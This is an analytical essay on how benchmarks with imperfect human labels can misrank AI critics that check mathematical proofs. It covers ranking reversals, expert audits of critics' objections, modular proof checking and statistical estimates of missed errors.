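On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI. As Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse*, some came with Lean proofs, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Many of its citations seemed irrelevant or confusing.

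The Lean version proves the theorem despite these problems. Much like an answer key, it confirms the paper's conclusion but not each sentence of the written argument. So an annotator labeling the prose should not enter −1 just because Lean accepted the formal proof, and a critic that objects to a sentence in the paper may well be right.

A paper and its Lean proof may not establish exactly the same result. Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but an error in the paper's derivation of the stronger one would not contradict anything Lean had checked.

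Formal proofs can also be very long. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Aaronson, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), puts the Lean code at 17.4 million lines. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can let Lean check those lines and check only the formal statement, its definitions and any assumptions. Labeling a written version of the proof would take much more work, because someone would have to match each sentence to the part of the code that proves it, and some sentences may have no counterpart.

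## Whether the labels can rank critics that outreason the annotators

Lean can check a formal statement, but most labels for ordinary proofs still record what a person concluded after reading them. A sceptic could argue that such labels stop being useful once critics reason better than the people who wrote them. The argument has three premises:

1. A label is an annotator's verdict on a proof, which may differ from the truth.
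2. Annotators miss some errors.
3. A better critic reports some of those errors, and the benchmark counts each report as a mistake.

If all three hold, there is a point beyond which a higher score means closer imitation of the annotators, not better checking.

### How a perfect critic can lose

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 proofs, of which 500 are flawed. The annotators find the error in 450 of these, miss it in the other 50, and never object to a sound proof. They therefore label 450 proofs flawed and 550 sound, but 50 of those 550 contain an error.

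A perfect critic names the right step in all 450 proofs labeled flawed, for an accuracy of 100%. It accepts only 500 of the 550 proofs labeled sound, or 90.9%, because the other 50 contain errors the annotators missed. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 100 × 90.9 ÷ 190.9 = 95.2, which is lower than the 100 scored by a critic that misses exactly the errors the annotators missed.

The table adds three weaker critics. All five accept every proof that is really sound.

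| Critic | Labeled errors found (of 450) | Unlabeled errors found (of 50) | Errors missed in all | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 225 | 5 | 270 | 66.5 |
| Middling | 360 | 15 | 125 | 87.8 |
| Good, with the annotators' blind spots | 410 | 0 | 90 | 95.3 |
| Perfect | 450 | 50 | 0 | 95.2 |
| Identical to the annotators | 450 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The third critic misses 90 errors and still scores slightly higher than the one that misses none. This reversal is a problem only near the top of the ranking. The middling critic still has 90 labeled errors and 35 unlabeled ones to find, and finding one more labeled error raises its score about 1.8 times as much as finding one more unlabeled error lowers it. If it improves, its score will almost certainly rise.

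The example also makes the generous assumption that the annotators always mark the right step. If they had marked 5% of the labeled errors at the wrong step, the perfect critic's score would fall to about 92.9.

Published scores for locating errors in proofs, such as GPT-5's 75.7 on Hard2Verify, are still some way below this range. GPT-5's score for the verdict alone, 89.5, is closer, and newer critics may be closer still.

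### Do critics find errors that annotators missed?

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked for such errors in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems. Their critic checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. The most effective version reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds one.

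With GPT-5-mini, this raised balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3 over a single reading, but accuracy on sound items fell from 91.7% to 85.0%. The team then examined by hand some proofs that its critics had rejected but the graders had given full marks.

| Critic | Cases examined | Critical error the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
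| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

"Critical" here includes gaps that would be hard to fill. For the three stronger critics, about half or more of the objections counted as false alarms identified real problems, and the drop in GPT-5-mini's accuracy on sound items was probably largely due to the labels. For the small Qwen model, nearly all of these objections were wrong. A disagreement with the label is therefore weak evidence of a critic's error until someone has read the objection.

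These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the graders missed. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs labeled sound, and half of the rejected proofs that were examined did contain a critical error. If the examined proofs are typical, 7% or 8% of the "sound" proofs are seriously flawed, which is close to the 9% in the worked example. But only 20 were examined, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 11%, and the people who judged the critic's objections had also designed it.

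AdvancedMathBench suggests the opposite, since Kong and colleagues attributed nearly all of GPT-5.5's rejections of sound proofs to excessive strictness. One likely reason for the difference is that their experts saw model-written assessments while labeling, so the labels probably already included the errors that models find easily. Another is the standard of justification, since readers can disagree about whether an omitted step is conventional or leaves a gap that is hard to fill.

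Selecting benchmark items for difficulty can also concentrate labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that keeping only the images that image classification models get wrong raises the share of images with wrong labels. When other models were tested on the remaining images, 48% of their apparent errors were on mislabeled ones. Makers of proof benchmarks also select for difficulty, so the same problem could arise there, though the percentage may differ.

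### Checking is easier than solving, but that is the wrong comparison

One reply to the sceptic is that people can check proofs they could not have written. Pandit and colleagues tested a version of this on models by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions from Hard2Verify. For each problem, they compared the share of steps the model got right when solving with the share where its grade matched the annotators' label. The second share was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that critics need not be as powerful as the models they check.

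The bar is lower than it looks, however. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, a critic that accepts every step judges six correctly. Each justified objection then raises that count by one, and each unjustified objection lowers it by one. The result therefore means that the models' objections were right more often than wrong, which doesn't show that checking is easy. It also depends on treating the annotators' labels as correct, so it can't show what happens when a critic reasons better than the annotators.

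Other evidence suggests that finding errors takes much of the same skill as proving things. Zheng and colleagues' annotators hesitated over problems they were unsure how to solve. Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and critiqued proofs for 31 doctoral-exam problems. Skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with accuracy on flawed proofs, but only 0.21 with balanced F1, because the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more sound ones.

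If checking is much easier than solving, an expert has an advantage when judging a model that writes proofs. That advantage disappears when the expert judges a critic, because the critic is also checking. Judging a critic would be easier if confirming an error that someone else has pointed out were easier than finding it. The difference is greatest when the error comes with a witness, such as a counterexample.

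### Limits on what a weaker judge can measure

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a general version of the ranking reversal in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. They focused on using language models' answers to score other models, but they point out that the results also apply to human crowdworkers.

On a task with two possible answers, scoring models against a judge's answers ranks them in exactly the reverse of the correct order if each model is right wherever the judge is right and on some other items as well. Let *J* be the judge's true accuracy and *c* the share of items on which a model is right and the judge is wrong. The model's true accuracy is *J* + *c*. It disagrees with the judge on exactly those items, so its score is 1 − *c*, which falls as its true accuracy rises.

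Real models don't improve on each other so neatly. Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3-70B judge ten leading models on a well-known multiple-choice test, on which it scores 79% itself. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

Labels that are mostly correct can still rank critics in the wrong order. If a share *r* of the judgements about a critic are correct, its score can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction, so the order of two critics is guaranteed only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). That gap is 10 points when 95% of judgements are correct, as in the worked example, and 2 points when 99% are. These are worst-case figures, and if wrong labels lower every critic's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays correct.

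One way out is to combine many ordinary labels with a few very reliable ones. Researchers can score a critic on a large set with ordinary labels, measure on a small set how far those scores differ from the reliable ones, and correct for the difference. This removes the bias, but the number of reliable labels it saves is limited. The most it can do is make each reliable label worth

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the ordinary and reliable scores over the items. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most ½ when the judge is right no more often than the model, provided the judge is right at least half the time. The factor is then at most two. If a good estimate would take 1,000 reliable labels, at least 500 are still necessary, however many ordinary labels there are.

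The theorem assumes that the reliable labels come from a random sample and that the judge's task is about as hard as the model's. If the judge's error rate is only a fraction ε of the model's, the limit rises to 2 ÷ ε. An expert whose error rate in assessing a critic's answers was a quarter of the critic's own might therefore make each reliable label worth up to eight. The gain depends heavily on how well experts can judge objections they would not have thought of.

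### Correcting a label after a critic objects

The best evidence on this comes from fact-checking. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on subjects the specialists had published on. The researchers hid 143 claims among them that they already knew to be true or false, including 120 with a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly.

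The specialists then audited a model's verdicts. Where the model disagreed with the current label, it had to give its evidence, and the specialist changed the label only if that evidence was stronger. After three rounds, each with a stronger model, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden claims were correct. The published percentages for the first round correspond to these counts:

| Specialist before the audit | Model | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
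|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 good corrections, and the model misled them only four times. But the audit corrected none of the 16 claims that both the specialists and the model had got wrong. Later rounds corrected more claims because a stronger model provided new evidence, but this doesn't help with errors that no available model can find.

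The audit in *DeepFact* comes close to a sandwiching experiment, in which people supervise a model that is better than they are at a task, and researchers check the results against a more reliable source of answers. In *DeepFact*, that source was the hidden claims. Proofs may be harder to audit than facts, since an objection to a fact can often quote a document. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of ProcessBench or PRM800K.

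Some direct evidence for proofs comes from *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), in which experts received AI-written proofs together with a model's explanation of what was wrong. The experts confirmed 26 of the 29 reported errors and found the other three proofs correct.

In other fields, many objections to labels are wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked at cybersecurity questions on which models disagreed with the answer key. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of these against authoritative sources and found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reviewed 344 suspicious items from fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 wrong labels and 68 mistakes by the models, while the rest were neither. Benchmark makers therefore can't simply adopt a strong critic's verdicts, and someone has to judge each objection.

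An objection is much easier to check when it is specific. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tell critics to quote the exact passage, explain why it fails given what the proof has established so far, and say which required conclusion is lost. A critic who objects to a missing justification has to name what remains unproved and may not just write "not shown".

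Experts don't have to confirm every missed error to put the ranking right. In the worked example, suppose they review all 50 of the perfect critic's unexpected objections and correct the labels they are persuaded about:

| Labels corrected (of 50) | Perfect critic | Critic identical to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 24 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| 40 | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 94.7 |

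The perfect critic takes the lead once the experts accept 24 of its objections, a little under half. If they accepted 80%, the share of good corrections that the specialists in *DeepFact* accepted, the critic would lead by more than three points.

The review has to cover every critic in the comparison, though. Suppose critics A and B each find all 450 labeled errors, accept every sound proof, and find a different 25 of the unlabeled errors. They are equally good, and both score 97.7. If experts review only A's objections and correct those 25 labels, A's score rises to 100. B's falls to 95.0, because it misses the 25 newly labeled errors and still loses marks for the 25 it found. A benchmark corrected using only one company's model may therefore favor that model.

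Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues are aware of the related risk that repeated updates could tune a benchmark to the reasoning style of the models used to challenge it. They plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

The specialists spent 65.5% of their time on the first pass and 34.5% on the three audits, partly because there were fewer disagreements to review each time. Reviewing most of the disagreements was nearly as accurate as reviewing all of them. In a simulation, reviewing a random three quarters in each round led to 89.5% correct labels instead of 90.9%, while reviewing only a quarter led to 76.2%.

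### Comparing critics by the proofs they improve

Huang, Tang and colleagues concluded that existing labels were no longer reliable for the strongest critics, so they also tried a comparison that needs no error labels. Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a critic based on the same model looked for errors, and Gemini revised its solutions. The team graded the final solutions by hand. Gemini scored 13 points out of 42 without a critic, 17 with a critic that read the whole proof repeatedly, and 22 with one that also read it in smaller and smaller parts.

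A critic that finds real errors should lead to better proofs, even if an annotator would have missed those errors. But people still have to grade the proofs, and a proof will earn full marks if they can't see its errors. The comparison also depends on how well the proof's author can use the criticism, and six problems are too few to separate critics of similar strength. On Problem 5, the score was higher without any critic.

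### Dividing a proof so that people can check it

Annotators might also miss fewer errors if they had less to keep in mind at once. Barkallah and colleagues' method, Pseudo-Formalization, applies this idea by rewriting a proof as separate modules. The links between modules may not form a loop, since a lemma that relied on itself, even indirectly, would prove nothing. A hierarchy also lets modules inherit assumptions. If a section begins "let *S* be a vector space", the lemmas inside it don't need to repeat this.

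Barkallah and colleagues call the result "good" if every module is short and uses few others, and the hierarchy is shallow. They prove that a language model of fixed size can check a good proof module by module in a number of calls proportional to *n*, the number of modules, and that the amount of text in each call does not depend on *n*. If a model instead reads the whole proof in one call, the amount of text it has to take in grows in proportion to the proof's length.

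The theorem is about the length of the checks and doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Shorter checks should be more reliable because language models tend to do worse as their input grows, and mathematicians presumably do too as they tire. The theorem also assumes that a good version of the proof already exists.

In the divisibility proof, one module would have the premise that *n* is a positive integer and the conclusion that 3 divides (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1). Its argument would cover only the cases *n* = 3*k* and *n* = 3*k* + 1. A reader who saw only this module would have a good chance of noticing that the case *n* = 3*k* + 2 is missing.

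However, the model that rewrites the proof might add the missing case while tidying up. Every module would then pass, and the original error would be gone, as happened with some of the Lean translations in the LeanSide study. When Barkallah and colleagues left out the stage in which a model compares the two versions, results on Hard2Verify got worse but were still better than when a model read the original proof. People using the modules for labeling would also need to compare them with the original.

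On the research-level proofs in FirstProofGradingBench, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 known errors in a single run with this method and 54% when it read each proof directly, a difference of about three errors. Precision was about the same, at 77% and 76%. Further runs raised the share found to 71% with this method and hardly changed it with direct reading.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the sceptic's argument. The readers were models, and human referees had already found the known errors, so the experiment does not show whether referees would find more if they had the modules. Some errors would be hard to see even in a short module, such as a false result that everyone in the field believes. Nor can a reader tell from any individual lemma that a proof answers the wrong question, which Barkallah and colleagues checked in a separate step.

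Dividing a proof into modules also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a reader wrongly objects to 1% of sound modules, a sound proof with 30 modules has a 26% chance of drawing at least one objection. Someone then has to decide which objections matter.

### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Using several annotators helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. If they miss errors independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors they all missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

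Suppose one expert finds 60 errors in a set of proofs, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. Together they have found 70. The second expert found 40 of the first expert's 60, or two thirds. If the second expert also found two thirds of all the errors, the total is 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75, so both experts missed about 5. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

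Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the proofs contained another 25 errors that neither expert could see, the three counts would be the same. The estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 100 and the experts would have missed 30.

The estimate can be far too low even if the experts work independently and each has some chance of finding every error, because they may find the same errors difficult. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, which each expert finds 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each expert finds 50 errors, and 33 are on both lists. The estimate is then 76 errors, about half the true total of 150. By that estimate the experts have missed 9 errors, but they have actually missed 83.

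Experts who have similar training and see the same reference solution and model-written suggestions probably miss many of the same errors. Models may too. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research showing that classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, and that a better classifier is usually right on nearly everything a weaker one gets right.

An expert and a model may be a more independent pair. In the first round of *DeepFact*, the specialists were wrong on 56 of the 143 hidden claims and the model on 39. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and both were in fact wrong on 16. This is encouraging, but the hidden claims included only errors that the researchers had thought of planting. The specialists also hadn't yet seen the model's verdicts. Once they have, the overlap can't be used to estimate what both would miss.

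### Showing that a critic is bad, that a find is real, or that nothing is missing

Imperfect labels can still show that a critic is bad. If 95% of the verdicts in a benchmark are right, a critic's true accuracy is within five points of its measured accuracy. A critic that agrees with 60% of the verdicts is therefore right on at most 65% of the proofs. Llama-3.3-70B located almost none of the errors in Hard2Verify, and no plausible number of wrong labels would make that a good result. The main other explanation to rule out for a low score is that the critic didn't know a labeling convention.

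A single expert can confirm an error that a critic reports by checking that one objection. The expert must be able to follow the explanation, but doesn't need to reason as well as the critic or rely on the other labels being right. People can therefore learn from a critic that is too good for its benchmark to measure. An objection that no expert can follow stays unresolved, even if it is correct.

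Certifying that a critic misses no errors is far harder than checking the errors it reports. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) describes the same difficulty for tools that look for wrong labels in datasets. Researchers can measure a tool's precision by checking the labels it flags, but measuring its true recall would mean rechecking the whole dataset, which is usually too expensive.

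Rechecking a sample takes less work. If experts recheck 300 randomly chosen proofs that a critic has accepted and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that they would find errors in at most about 1% of all the proofs it accepts. If they would notice only half of the flawed proofs, the limit on the share that are actually flawed is about 2%. But the experts can measure their detection rate only on known errors, such as planted ones, and the errors that get past a very strong critic may be much harder to notice.
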